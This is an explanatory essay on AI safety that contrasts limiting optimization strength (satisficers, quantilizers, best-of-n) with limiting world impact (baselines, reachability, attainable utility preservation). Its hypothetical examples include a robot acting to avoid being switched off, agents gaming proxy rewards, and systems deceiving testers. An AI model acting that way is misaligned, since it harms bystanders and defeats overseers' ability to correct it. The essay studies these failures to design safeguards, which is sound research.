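# Limiting how hard an agent optimizes versus limiting what it changes in the world

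## Two ways to restrain an agent

Mild optimization and low impact are two proposals from AI safety research for making an agent less dangerous when its goal contains mistakes. A mildly optimizing agent tries only hard enough to achieve its goal adequately. A low-impact agent pursues its goal while leaving the rest of the world roughly as it would otherwise have been. The two would behave similarly on many everyday tasks, which is probably one reason people confuse them. But they restrict different quantities, and a single action can rate very low on one and very high on the other.

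### Painting one car pink

The standard example is asking an advanced AI to paint one car pink. *Mild optimization*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, uses it to describe how people hope the AI will behave and how they fear it will. They hope it will paint the car and stop, and fear it will fill galaxies with pink cars.

A *plan* is a course of action, such as buying a tin of paint, taping over the windows and spraying. A *policy* is more general: a rule that fixes what the agent will do in every situation it might meet, including what it does when the shop has run out of pink. Where nothing hangs on the difference, "plan" covers both. No plan settles exactly what will happen, so the agent needs a way to score plans under uncertainty, and the usual score is *expected utility*. The designers assign every possible outcome $o$ a number $U(o)$, its utility. The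 agent multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome under the plan $\pi$ and adds up the products:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = \sum_o P(o \mid \pi)\, U(o)$$

If an outcome with at least one pink car has utility 1 and every other outcome has utility 0, the expected utility of a plan is simply the probability that it produces a pink car. A *maximizer* is an agent that always takes the plan it scores highest, however small the gain over the next best. AI researchers commonly use it as their model of an ideal agent, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) notes. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley.)

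The people who asked for a pink car also want the agent to leave the neighbour's car alone, keep paint out of the drains and hurt nobody, along with many other things they didn't think to list. The goal they gave the agent mentions only the car. A goal like this, which leaves out or misstates part of what its designers want, is a *proxy objective*. MIRI gives the example of a maximizer that is tasked with making money on the stock market and disregards whether it crashes the market. Stuart Russell, quoted in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), explains that when a system optimizes over many variables and the objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values.

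A better specification would narrow the gap between the intended goal and the one the system ends up with, but probably not close it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization keep a trained model from satisfying its objective perfectly, so even a flawless specification would not give the system exactly the intended goal.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable maximizer brings about a catastrophe unless its proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true goal. Without that much information, an agent that ignored the proxy altogether would do better. The paper also treats "optimization pressure" as adjustable and shows, for finite sets of policies and outcomes, that an agent under enough constraint can use a modest proxy to improve on the present level of performance.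 A flawed goal can therefore be worth having in a restrained agent, though designers would still have to find the right level of pressure.

### Why a goal that can be finished is not enough

An agent whose goal is to make as many pink cars as possible always has a reason to make another. If its goal is just one pink car, it gets the full value of 1 from the first and nothing from a second. But this modest target may not be enough to restrain the agent by itself.

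A maximizer ranks plans by their probability of achieving its goal. Suppose the goal is at least one pink car, and an ordinary paint job has a 0.999 chance of achieving it. A more elaborate plan also paints several more cars in case somebody steals the first, and locks the neighbours indoors so that nobody can interfere, which raises the chance to 0.9999. The maximizer takes the elaborate plan for the extra 0.0009, because its utility function gives no weight to the neighbours. According to LessWrong's entry, an agent will use up all the energy in the universe if every plan has a rival that scores slightly better by using one more erg (a tiny unit of energy).

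An agent with a limited goal may still keep optimizing because it never becomes certain that it has succeeded. *Task (AI goal)*, an article on Arbital, a former encyclopedia site with many pages on AI alignment, illustrates this with the cartoon of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broomstick fills a cauldron and floods the workshop. In the article's version, the broomstick gets the maximum score of 1 if one cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by one o'clock. Its cameras or memory might be faulty, so the probability it assigns to the cauldron being full never reaches exactly 1, and adding another bucket raises that probability slightly. There is always a more laborious policy with a slightly higher expected score, so a maximizer puts in as much effort as it can.

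In a talk published by MIRI as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor gave a version that involves people. A robot that just walks over and makes a sandwich succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time. Part of the remaining risk is that somebody might switch it off, so a policy that makes such interventions less likely could raise the figure to 99.9999 per cent. Pursuing that small gain brings the robot into conflict with people, although its designers only asked for a sandwich.

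One response is to penalize the agent for the resources it uses. If the utility function includes a penalty for using paint, money and electricity, the maximizer stops once the penalty for using more outweighs the value of a slightly higher probability of success. This works for every resource the penalty covers. Taylor and colleagues discuss a system that builds a house for a homeless family and might strip the neighbouring houses for materials. They say designers can add a penalty for that, but cannot always foresee which penalties they will need.

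Arbital's own fix is to accept any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95. An agent with this rule is called a *satisficer*. It has no reason to pursue the endless series, because it treats all policies that pass as equally good. But flooding the whole workshop also passes, as does filling the cauldron and then destroying the world after one o'clock. Arbital attributes these failures to two omissions, since the rule does not yet forbid "excess efforts" or "excess impacts".

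### Where each limit acts

A maximizer's decision has two parts, a score and a rule for using it:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$$

An *effort limit* replaces the rule "take the highest-scoring plan" with a weaker one, without changing how plans are scored. For example, a satisficer accepts any plan whose score meets a threshold, and a *quantilizer* draws a plan at random from the best-scoring fraction of some trusted set.

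An *impact limit* changes what the agent is choosing for. In its simplest form the agent still takes the highest score, but the score now contains a penalty:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \big(\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] - \lambda\, d(\pi, \pi_0)\big)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the *baseline*, usually the agent doing nothing. The *impact measure* $d$ is a formula for how much the plan changes the world relative to that baseline, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that change is penalized. Researchers have proposed many impact measures, including attainable utility preservation, which penalizes changes in how well the agent could achieve other goals. A designer can also replace the penalty with a fixed limit and exclude every plan whose impact exceeds it.

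Suppose the ordinary paint job has an impact penalty of 0.01 and the one that locks up the neighbours has a penalty of 0.40. The ordinary job now scores 0.989 and the elaborate one 0.5999, so a maximizer with this impact limit paints the car and leaves the neighbours alone. Because it is still a maximizer, it would choose between two harmless plans based on a difference in the tenth decimal place. An agent under an effort limit would not pursue such a small gain, but whether it leaves the neighbours alone depends on the rule. Both plans pass a threshold of 0.95, while an agent that picks at random from the plans a careful garage worker might try would almost never pick the elaborate one.

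The two limits also have different effects at their strictest settings. With no selection at all, the agent picks a plan without regard to its score, and that plan may still change a lot. With no impact allowed, the agent leaves the world at the baseline, so the car stays unpainted. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes these two zero points in the research literature. Some models of over-optimization compare an agent's performance with the performance reached under no optimization. Work on side effects (changes the agent causes that its task did not call for) typically uses the state where the agent takes no action as a baseline for measuring change, not performance.

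Older discussions made much the same distinction. An AI Alignment Forum entry treats mild optimization as a very general limitation on a system, like restricting which subjects it can model. Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes low impact as partly a limitation and partly a matter of the system's goals, because an AI with a successful impact penalty would not want to carry out larger-scale plans.

### Three things that people call effort

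The word "effort" is confusing here because writers use it for at least three quantities. It can mean the computing time an agent takes to settle on a plan. It can mean the resources that the plan uses up in the world, as in Arbital's description of the broomstick's policies becoming more and more "effortful" with each bucket. It can also mean strength of selection, or how picky the agent is among the plans open to it. From here on, effort means strength of selection.

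There is a standard way to put a number on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed counting how small a target an optimizer hits. Applied to plans, the recipe is to take a measure $\mu$ over all the available plans, find the share of them that score at least as well as the chosen one, and express that share in bits:

$$\text{selection}(\pi) = -\log_2\ \mu\{\pi' : \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi'] \ge \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]\}$$

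An agent that picks the second best of eight equally weighted plans has chosen from the top quarter, which is two bits of optimization. If only one plan in a million is at least as good as the one it picks, that is 19.9 bits.

Computing time is a poor substitute for this figure. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compared two puzzles. One asks for the number that must be added to a given number to reach a given total. The other asks for the true-or-false settings that give a long logical formula the required value. Both can be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success, which means the right answers represent the same number of bits. The first takes one subtraction, but nobody knows a method that solves the second kind efficiently in general. A cap on computing time would therefore stop the second search and allow the first, even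 though both select equally strongly. Faster hardware would also allow more search within the same time limit.

A penalty for using energy or materials is a term in the agent's score, so it works like a narrow impact limit. It doesn't limit how hard the agent optimizes, because the agent can still be extremely selective in finding the plan that uses the least of both.

The distinction also matters for present-day systems, where engineers already restrain optimization by capping training updates, the number of candidate answers from which a system picks the best, or the rounds of an automatic search for better prompts. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that the guarantee from such a cap depends on the quantity it actually controls. A budget for prompt edits, for example, limits the edits, but engineers still have to test how much the system's behaviour changed.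 The cap on candidates comes closest to an effort limit in the sense used here, since picking the best of sixteen random candidates represents roughly four bits of optimization.

### A dam gate and a chess move

A computer that controls a dam might be given the task of lowering the reservoir by this evening. It can leave the gate shut or open it, and it opens the gate because that plan scores higher. This floods the valley below, even though the agent only chose the better of two options (one bit of selection), did almost no computing, and spent very little on electricity for the gate's motor.

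A chess program in a difficult position might have about thirty legal moves at each turn. Ignoring the opponent's replies, there are 30⁴, or 810,000, ways to choose its next four moves. If exactly one of them wins, finding it represents 19.6 bits of optimization. The program may run for hours, but its physical effect on the board is to move a piece a few centimetres.

An effort limit of five bits would let the dam computer open the gate but stop the chess program from finding its win. Any reasonably strict impact limit would keep the gate closed and allow the chess win. Yudkowsky's essay gives a more extreme example than the dam, in which a single switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and setting it takes one bit. Armstrong made a point similar to the chess example, that bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. He saw no reason to fear an AI whose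 solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better.

One objection to the figure of one bit for the dam is that it depends on giving both options equal weight. If the weights instead reflect what careful operators do, and they open the gate on one day in a thousand, opening it counts as about ten bits, and a strict effort limit would probably block it. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) raised a related objection using two equally easy-to-press buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Yudkowsky's measure, when it counts outcomes, assigns vastly more optimization to one press than to the other. The commenter concluded that finding the right default distribution is basically the whole problem, which seems true for effort limits too. However, the ten bits depend on how rarely operators open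 the gate, and the calculation doesn't include the volume of water. If operators opened the gate every week for good reasons, the count would be low even on a day when people were camping downstream.

Both ideas came from the same small circle of researchers. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), Armstrong proposed that an AI maximize its utility minus a penalty for changing the world, after the more obvious approach of building a satisficer had "proved unlikely to work". *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) later developed this idea as an alternative to writing goals that are safe in themselves. Taylor returned to satisficing in 2015 with the quantilizer, which gave a precise form to the limit on how hard an agent optimizes.

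The dam and the chess program show only that how hard an agent optimizes can differ from how much it changes the world. They don't show in which realistic cases one limit succeeds and the other fails, whether a designer with one limit that worked well could do without the other, or why the people who wrote research agendas in 2016 wanted both.

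## How optimization effort is limited

Engineers have long used simple methods to limit how hard programs optimize. Makers of computer games often restrict how many moves ahead a chess opponent searches, because at full strength it would beat nearly every customer. Taylor and colleagues see this as a response to a goal that is hard to write down, which is to challenge the player but not too much. They also mention early stopping, in which engineers end a system's training before it fits its data too closely. These methods are ad hoc, and penalizing computing time has the further weakness that time doesn't reliably measure how strongly a program selects among plans. Satisficers and quantilizers instead limit that selection directly.

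### Satisficers

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested satisficing for advanced AI, where the system accepts any plan whose score passes a threshold. He borrowed the idea from Herbert Simon's work of the 1950s.

The rule doesn't specify which acceptable plan the agent takes, so the outcome depends largely on the order in which the agent considers them. If it considers easy plans first, it takes one and the rule works as intended. But Taylor and colleagues describe a clever system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9 per cent probability of success. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many paperclips as is physically possible. That strategy may well pass the threshold, in which case the agent accepts it and stops looking. It has barely searched, yet it does what a maximizer with no limit on its paperclip goal would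 do. Bostrom acknowledged this flaw.

Moving the threshold doesn't help much, because the extreme plans tend to score highest. A lower threshold still allows them, and a higher one excludes the ordinary plans first.

Satisficing permits mild behaviour but doesn't require it. According to LessWrong's entry on mild optimization, an agent's reasoning has many steps at which taking the highest-ranked option is just as easy as taking a random good one, so the agent might choose an extreme plan even when many ordinary ones would do. It might also hand the job to a maximizer, if that plan is also good enough.

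### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer closes this gap by specifying how the agent picks. It needs a *base distribution*, which is a trusted spread of probability over plans, and a fraction $q$ between 0 and 1. The base distribution could, for example, weight each plan by how likely a human is to try it. The agent then does three things:

1. It scores every plan by expected utility.
2. It goes down the list from the best plan and keeps plans until their base probabilities add up to $q$. If the last plan would overshoot, it keeps only part of that plan's probability.
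3. It draws one of the kept plans at random, in proportion to the base probabilities it kept.

Suppose the habits of garage workers supply the base distribution for painting one car pink. The numbers below are invented.

| Plan | Base probability | Score | Chance at q = 0.1 | Chance at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paint several cars and lock the neighbours indoors | 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
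| Sand, prime and spray two coats | 0.04 | 0.999 | 0.4 | 0.9999 |
| Spray two coats without sanding | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.59999 | 0 |
| Spray one coat | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Brush on leftover house paint | 0.359999 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

A quantilizer at $q = 0.1$ locks up the neighbours once in 100,000 jobs and otherwise does decent work. If a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 drew plans at random from the base distribution until one passed, it would be a quantilizer with $q$ of about 0.64, the share of base probability that passes.

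At $q = 1$ the agent imitates the garage workers. As $q$ shrinks towards 0, it approaches a maximizer that considers only plans a garage worker might conceivably try. Setting $q = 0.1$ narrows the choice by 3.3 bits, and $q = 0.01$ narrows it by 6.6 bits.

MIRI's announcement of the quantilizer gives another example, an AI that has to reduce cancer rates. The AI could do this by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness, so that people die before they get cancer. A flawed goal might give this plan a high score, but a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it if it has low probability under the base distribution.

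### The guarantee

The kept plans have a total base probability of $q$. To turn these into chances that add up to 1, the agent divides each of them by $q$. A fully kept plan therefore becomes exactly $1/q$ times as likely as before, a partly kept plan less than that, and every other plan gets zero. Writing $D$ for the base distribution and $Q_q$ for the quantilizer's choice, this means

$$Q_q(\pi) \le \frac{D(\pi)}{q}$$

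for every plan. Adding up over all the plans that might lead to some event gives the same ceiling for the event. If careful humans cause a certain harm once in a million attempts, a quantilizer at $q = 0.01$ causes it at most once in 10,000. The first row of the table reaches this ceiling exactly.

The limit also applies to average costs. According to MIRI, the expected cost of relying on a quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution for $q = 0.1$, and at most 100 times for $q = 0.01$.

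Designers can use this guarantee without knowing which plans are dangerous, as long as they believe the base distribution rarely produces harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes this as appealing because designers can specify a safe class of actions without trusting any individual action in it. It also says the approach "leaves a lot to be desired".

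### Why no other rule does better in the worst case

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer is the best possible rule under a particular kind of uncertainty. Suppose the true value of a plan is its score minus a hidden, nonnegative cost $c(\pi)$. The designers otherwise know only that this cost averages at most $k$ under the base distribution. They want a rule that does well even if the cost is distributed across plans in the worst possible way.

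If a rule makes some plan $\pi$ $m$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, an adversary can put the entire hidden cost on that plan by setting the cost to $k/D(\pi)$ there and to zero everywhere else. This is allowed because the average cost under the base distribution is still $k$, but the average under the agent's rule is $mk$. A maximizer that always takes the one-in-a-million plan in the table could therefore incur a million times the average cost under the base distribution.

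To keep the worst case down to $k/q$, a rule must therefore never give a plan more than $1/q$ times its base probability. The highest average score under that restriction comes from giving the best plan as much probability as the ceiling allows, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out. That is the quantilizer. Its average true value is at least

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}$$

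This formula also shows how a badly chosen $q$ lowers the guarantee. Suppose the hidden cost in the garage averages 0.001. Plain imitation has an average score of 0.902 and a guaranteed value of 0.901. At $q = 0.1$, the score is 0.994 and the guarantee is 0.984. At $q = 0.01$, the score rises to 0.999, but the hidden cost could be as high as 0.1, so the guarantee drops to 0.899, slightly worse than imitation. Nobody knows $k$ in practice, so the designers would have to estimate it.

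The proof depends on the hidden part only making plans worse. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out what happens when it can also make them better. ("Specification-gaming" means scoring well on the stated goal in a way the designers didn't want.) Taylor's result still holds if there is a limit to how much better. If losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either pure maximizing or pure imitation, because no choice can lose more than the limit.

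If neither harms nor benefits are bounded, only imitating humans gives any guarantee. An adversary can assign enormous harms to plans that the agent picks more often than a human would, and enormous benefits to plans it picks less often. These cancel out under the base distribution, but not under the agent's.

Carey's forum post *when to use quantilization* says this last case is the right model for a fully general, autonomous agent, since ordinary actions can have complicated effects far into the future. For narrower tasks, it gives several conditions for using quantilization. Doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator must be enough. The humans must have put everything important into either the stated goal or their demonstrations, and the agent must not make huge unseen benefits rarer. The score must also rise steeply enough to make departing from imitation worthwhile. Carey thought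 it an open question whether any realistic and important task meets these conditions.

Carey shows that the easier method of adding a bonus for resembling the demonstrations and then maximizing the total does not give the same protection when there is a continuous range of actions. The agent still settles on a single action, and an adversary can assign an unlimited loss to that action.

### Finding a base distribution

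A ceiling of $1/q$ is reassuring for rare harms but does little to limit common ones. If garage workers pour leftover paint down the drain on 2 per cent of jobs, a quantilizer at $q = 0.1$ could do so on up to 20 per cent. At $q = 0.01$ the ceiling is above 100 per cent, so it rules nothing out. The harm becomes more frequent only if it tends to go with high scores, as it might if skipping the clean-up leaves more time for a second coat.

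*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* uses an exact calculation to show the same problem for other bounded methods. Its imaginary system has only five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.3085 before any optimization. One proxy overrated outputs that were rare and poor. Optimizing freely for this proxy first raised the true reward to about 0.666, then lowered it to 0.398 as the pressure increased. A method that could only shift the outputs within fixed bounds did better, ending at 0.603.

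The other proxy's error was close to the system's ordinary behaviour. With this proxy, true reward fell below its starting value under both free optimization and selection among candidates, and the bounded method could end with a proxy score of 0.870 and a true reward of only 0.042. The calculation used only five outputs and no language model, but it is enough to refute the idea that staying close to the starting point is always safe.

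A base distribution also has to be useful, which Taylor and colleagues consider the main problem with quantilizers. A random plan from the top 1 per cent must be likely to solve the task, and a random plan from the whole distribution must be safe. Human behaviour probably meets both requirements for painting cars. For a task like curing Parkinson's disease, perhaps one in a billion of the plans a scientist might try would work. The designers would then need a $q$ of about a billionth, and at that setting a harm that humans cause once in a billion attempts could become certain. Running the quantilizer would also take more computation. The obvious method is to draw many plans, score them and choose among the best, which here means drawing about a billion plans to find one worth keeping.

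LessWrong's entry raises a similar concern about the long run. If a good future is very unlikely on the current course, a quantilizer would probably fail to bring it about.

Ordinary human behaviour may not even be a low-harm starting point. Small actions can have very large consequences that nobody foresees. For example, a delivery van that leaves a minute later may cause one accident and prevent another. These harms and benefits roughly balance under the base distribution, but a quantilizer might keep or multiply the harms without keeping the benefits. MIRI reports that Taylor herself identified this weakness, in cases where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

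People can also spoil a base distribution by reacting to it. In the discussion under *when to use quantilization*, one reply suggests hiring a teacher by picking at random from all teachers whose pupils score above some threshold on tests. This works best if the pool has only a fixed amount of "counterfeit performance" (scores inflated by teaching to the test). If the teachers know the rule and all inflate their scores as much as they can, the assumption behind the guarantee no longer holds.

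### Many decisions in a row

The guarantee covers only one decision. An agent that makes ten separate decisions at $q = 0.1$ can make each choice ten times as likely as a human would, so any particular sequence of ten choices can become $10^{10}$ (ten billion) times as likely. A sequence that humans would produce once in ten billion attempts might become certain.

This matters only for harms that depend on a combination of choices. If the total harm is just the sum of the harm from each decision, its expected value is still at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution. So quantilizing each decision separately is often fine, but it is hard to know beforehand that a harm won't depend on the combination.

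Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution gives each option a probability of one half. Optimization can at most double the probability of any one decision, and no single trade does much damage. But if another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the resulting file as a program after a million minutes, the right sequence of trades could write and start a dangerous AI. Nobody would build such a machine on purpose, but it shows that a series of decisions can cause harm that can't be seen by examining each decision separately.

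One fix is to quantilize the whole sequence of decisions as a single plan. Suppose an agent picks two numbers between 0 and 1, the base distribution is uniform, and a higher sum scores better. If the agent quantilizes each number separately at $q = 1/8$, both come from the top eighth of the range. Such pairs have a base probability of 1/64, so a harm that occurs only with them becomes 64 times as likely. If the agent instead quantilizes the pair at $q = 1/8$, no harm can become more than 8 times as likely. The drawback is that the agent then has only three bits of selection for the whole plan, instead of three for each decision.

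A less restrictive repair exists for environments that have a finite number of states and known rules for moving between them. It assumes that every harm attaches to being in some state, and compares how often the agent and a trusted *reference policy* visit each one. (This pattern of visits is called a policy's state-visitation distribution.) With $Z_\pi(s)$ for the agent's visits to state $s$ and $Z_\sigma(s)$ for those of the reference policy, the agent chooses the policy that maximizes

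$$\mathbb{E}_{Z_\pi}[R] - \eta\, \max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}$$

where $R$ is the proxy reward and $\eta$ sets how much hidden harm the designers fear. The second term looks for the state that the agent visits most disproportionately. Ten small departures from the reference policy cost nothing extra unless they lead somewhere the reference policy rarely goes.

A computer can find this policy in polynomial time, so the calculation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. But the model of the world has to include the states where the harm occurs. If the model left out the file in the trading example, the repair wouldn't account for the danger either.

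### Tests in simulated worlds

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested a quantilizing agent on a small grid. The grid had one to four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, one corrupt tile that displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, and empty tiles with a reward of 0.1. An agent using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. After a million steps, the quantilizing agent had a similar displayed reward but a much higher true reward, averaged over 100 runs. But its results varied much more from run to run, and its best setting depended on the number of goal tiles, which a designer wouldn't necessarily know.

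Carey used harder tasks and human demonstrations. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards. Carey compared them with agents that imitated all the demonstrations and with agents trained to maximize the proxy.

- In Mountain Car, a car had to get out of a valley quickly, but the proxy rewarded being far to the right. The maximizing agent stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish.
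- In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to move forwards without falling, but the proxy rewarded leaning forwards. The maximizing agent leaned and fell over.
- In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's own score, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The maximizing agent trapped the ball.

The quantilizers had higher true reward than the maximizing agents in all three tasks. The quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation in Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was Video Pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. This is probably because the agents learned from a few hundred or a few thousand recorded attempts, so they only approximated the quantilizer in the proof. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is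 too generous, since imitation was also a baseline.

### Softened selection in current models

*Best-of-n* sampling, in which a separate scoring model picks the best of $n$ candidate answers, is closely related to quantilizing. An answer can only be picked if it is among the $n$ draws, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times its ordinary probability. Best-of-16 can therefore make an answer at most 16 times as likely as it ordinarily is, which is the same limit as for a quantilizer with $q = 1/16$.

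Even with that ceiling, the scoring model's mistakes can still do damage. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues with 25 per cent noise in the preference labels, about as much disagreement as human raters show. Performance got worse once $n$ exceeded 16.

One response is to make the final choice partly random. *Soft best-of-n*, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies, draws one of the candidates at random, favouring those with higher scores to a degree set by $\beta$. At a very high $\beta$ the method is ordinary best-of-n, and at a very low one the scores barely affect the choice.

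*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It fixed the number of candidates at 75 and varied $\beta$. Without selection, the robot completed the task safely in 43.8 per cent of cases and broke a safety rule in 10.3 per cent. The better settings improved on that baseline by about 8 to 9 percentage points. A very soft setting of 0.5 lost most of the gain because it wasted useful information in the scores. Sharp selection favoured candidates whose scores were too high by mistake. No single $\beta$ was best for both safe completion and violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the method a "modest mitigation".

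It is unclear how far such results carry over to stronger optimizers. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes several ways that selecting for a proxy can break its link with the real goal, and argues that each tends to appear at a higher level of optimization than the one before. In the last, other agents deliberately manipulate the proxy. This is particularly hard to observe in weak systems, partly because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over. An engineer who tunes $\beta$ on today's errors may therefore not be tuning it for the errors that stronger optimizers will make.

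Google DeepMind's safety strategy, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies mainly on supervision and containment rather than on limiting optimization. Its first defence against a system that knowingly acts against its developers' intentions is better supervision during training, in which AI systems help people judge the model's work. If that fails, monitoring and restricted access should still limit the harm. The paper acknowledges that some other approaches could offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but considers it unclear whether they will be ready in time, so it focuses on measures that developers can easily add to current training methods. By that standard, soft best-of-n is a reasonable candidate with a small benefit. A quantilizer with its full guarantee is much further from being usable, because nobody has a trusted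 base distribution for the tasks on which people would most want to use it.

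## How change in the world is limited

An impact limit combines a baseline, an impact measure and a penalty weight or budget, and a mistake in any one of them can make the other two useless.

Armstrong and Levinstein want the task score to have a maximum that the agent can nearly reach without much trouble, and the penalty to have no maximum. Otherwise the agent could offset the penalty by scoring more points on the task. If each paperclip earned one point and taking over a country carried a penalty of a million points, the agent would take over any country that yielded more than a million paperclips.

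### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, but with this baseline, changes the agent didn't cause also count. Researchers test impact limits in gridworlds (simulated worlds a few squares across), one of which contains a person who is about to eat some sushi. Eating the sushi would change the world from its starting state, so the agent has a reason to stop the person.

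Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the agent on. The sushi disappears in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. The comparison is meaningful only if there is some real chance that the agent stays off, so they imagine the start signal passing through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it. They also put the machine in a sealed box to hide whether the agent is running, since the penalty is supposed to restrain it. If people could see that it had failed to start, they would probably investigate and try again, and the baseline would then include all that activity.

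This baseline gets worse with time. After ten years of useful work, the agent would still compare its effects with a world that never had it, even though people may have come to depend on much of what it did. It would also have a reason to cancel out the benefits of its work, a problem known as offsetting.

A newer alternative compares each action with doing nothing from this step on. Whatever the agent has already done becomes part of the baseline, so it gains nothing by undoing it, but it also has no reason to clean up after an accident. Doing nothing can also be harmful. If the agent is driving a van, doing nothing means letting go of the wheel. Staying on the road is a large change compared with crashing, so the agent is penalized for steering. If the agent looks ahead, it may refuse to start any job that would be dangerous to abandon halfway, such as driving or surgery.

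No baseline here is neutral, since each contains a decision about which events the agent should answer for.

### Distance over chosen variables

Armstrong and Levinstein's first measure describes the world using a very large number of unrelated variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and closing figures from the Shanghai stock exchange. They think that restraining a superintelligent AI would take millions, if not billions, of variables. The variables don't have to matter to anyone. They hope that an agent can't gain much power without disturbing some of them.

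Two possible worlds count as the same if all the variables match. Let $V_w$ be the list of values in world $w$, $X$ the event that the agent comes on and $\neg X$ the event that it doesn't. The penalty is the largest difference that $X$ makes to the probability of any list:

$$R = \max_w\ \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

The designers have to leave out variables that directly show whether the agent is running. The agent's own electricity consumption is unsuitable, but a whole country's might be suitable, because the agent's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

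This formula can give a tiny value for a large change. Suppose there are a million equally likely variable lists without the agent, and the agent moves the world to a different million, also equally likely. Every list that was possible before is now impossible, but no single probability has changed by more than one in a million, so $R$ is 0.000001. $R$ is large only if the agent steers the world towards a few particular outcomes. Adding up the differences instead of taking the largest would fix this case, and Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could work.

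They also suggest measuring impact with a large set of utility functions. The impact is low if learning whether the agent was turned on barely changes the expected value of any of them. AUP is fairly similar, but it looks at how well the agent *could* satisfy each one if it tried.

### Relative reachability

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure that doesn't need a list of unrelated variables. It is based on which states of the world the agent can still reach. Breaking a vase counts as impact because the agent can't make it intact again, whereas moving the vase to another shelf counts for little because the agent can move it back.

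Let $C(x; s)$ be how easily the agent can reach state $s$ from state $x$, on a scale from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediate. With $x_t$ as the actual state and $b_t$ as the baseline state, the penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states $S$:

$$d(x_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(C(b_t; s) - C(x_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses count. An action incurs no penalty for opening up many new states, even if the agent controls the building in some of them.

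The researcher Alex Turner devised a small example in 2018 to explain AUP, and it also works here. An agent stands next to a bucket of paint. It can knock the bucket over, which paints the square to its right. It can also enter a closet through a one-way door or do nothing. There are four states, since the agent is either inside or outside the closet and the square is either painted or not. For simplicity, a state counts as 1 if the agent can reach it at all.

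If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four states. If it paints, it can reach only the two painted states, a loss of 2/4. If it enters the closet, it can neither get out nor reach the paint, so it can reach only the state it is then in. That is a loss of 3/4, so entering the closet has a larger impact than painting.

The sum over all states is hard to apply in realistic settings. Thirty light switches have more than a billion combinations, and the measure weights them all equally, whether or not anyone cares about them. Turner also objected that the measure depends on a sensible way of dividing the world into states. If the states tracked every speck of dust, almost every action would be irreversible.

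### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's own measure replaces states with goals. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which the agent isn't supposed to pursue. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, if it then tried its best. The difference between a goal's current value and its attainable value is like that between the money in someone's account and the money they could make in the next year. AUP averages the changes relative to doing nothing, $\varnothing$:

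$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Because of the absolute value, gains count as well as losses. Turner wanted this partly as a brake on agents that gather power.

In the paint example, the four auxiliary goals are a painted square, an unpainted square, being in the closet and being outside it. Each is worth 1 if the agent achieves it and 0 otherwise.

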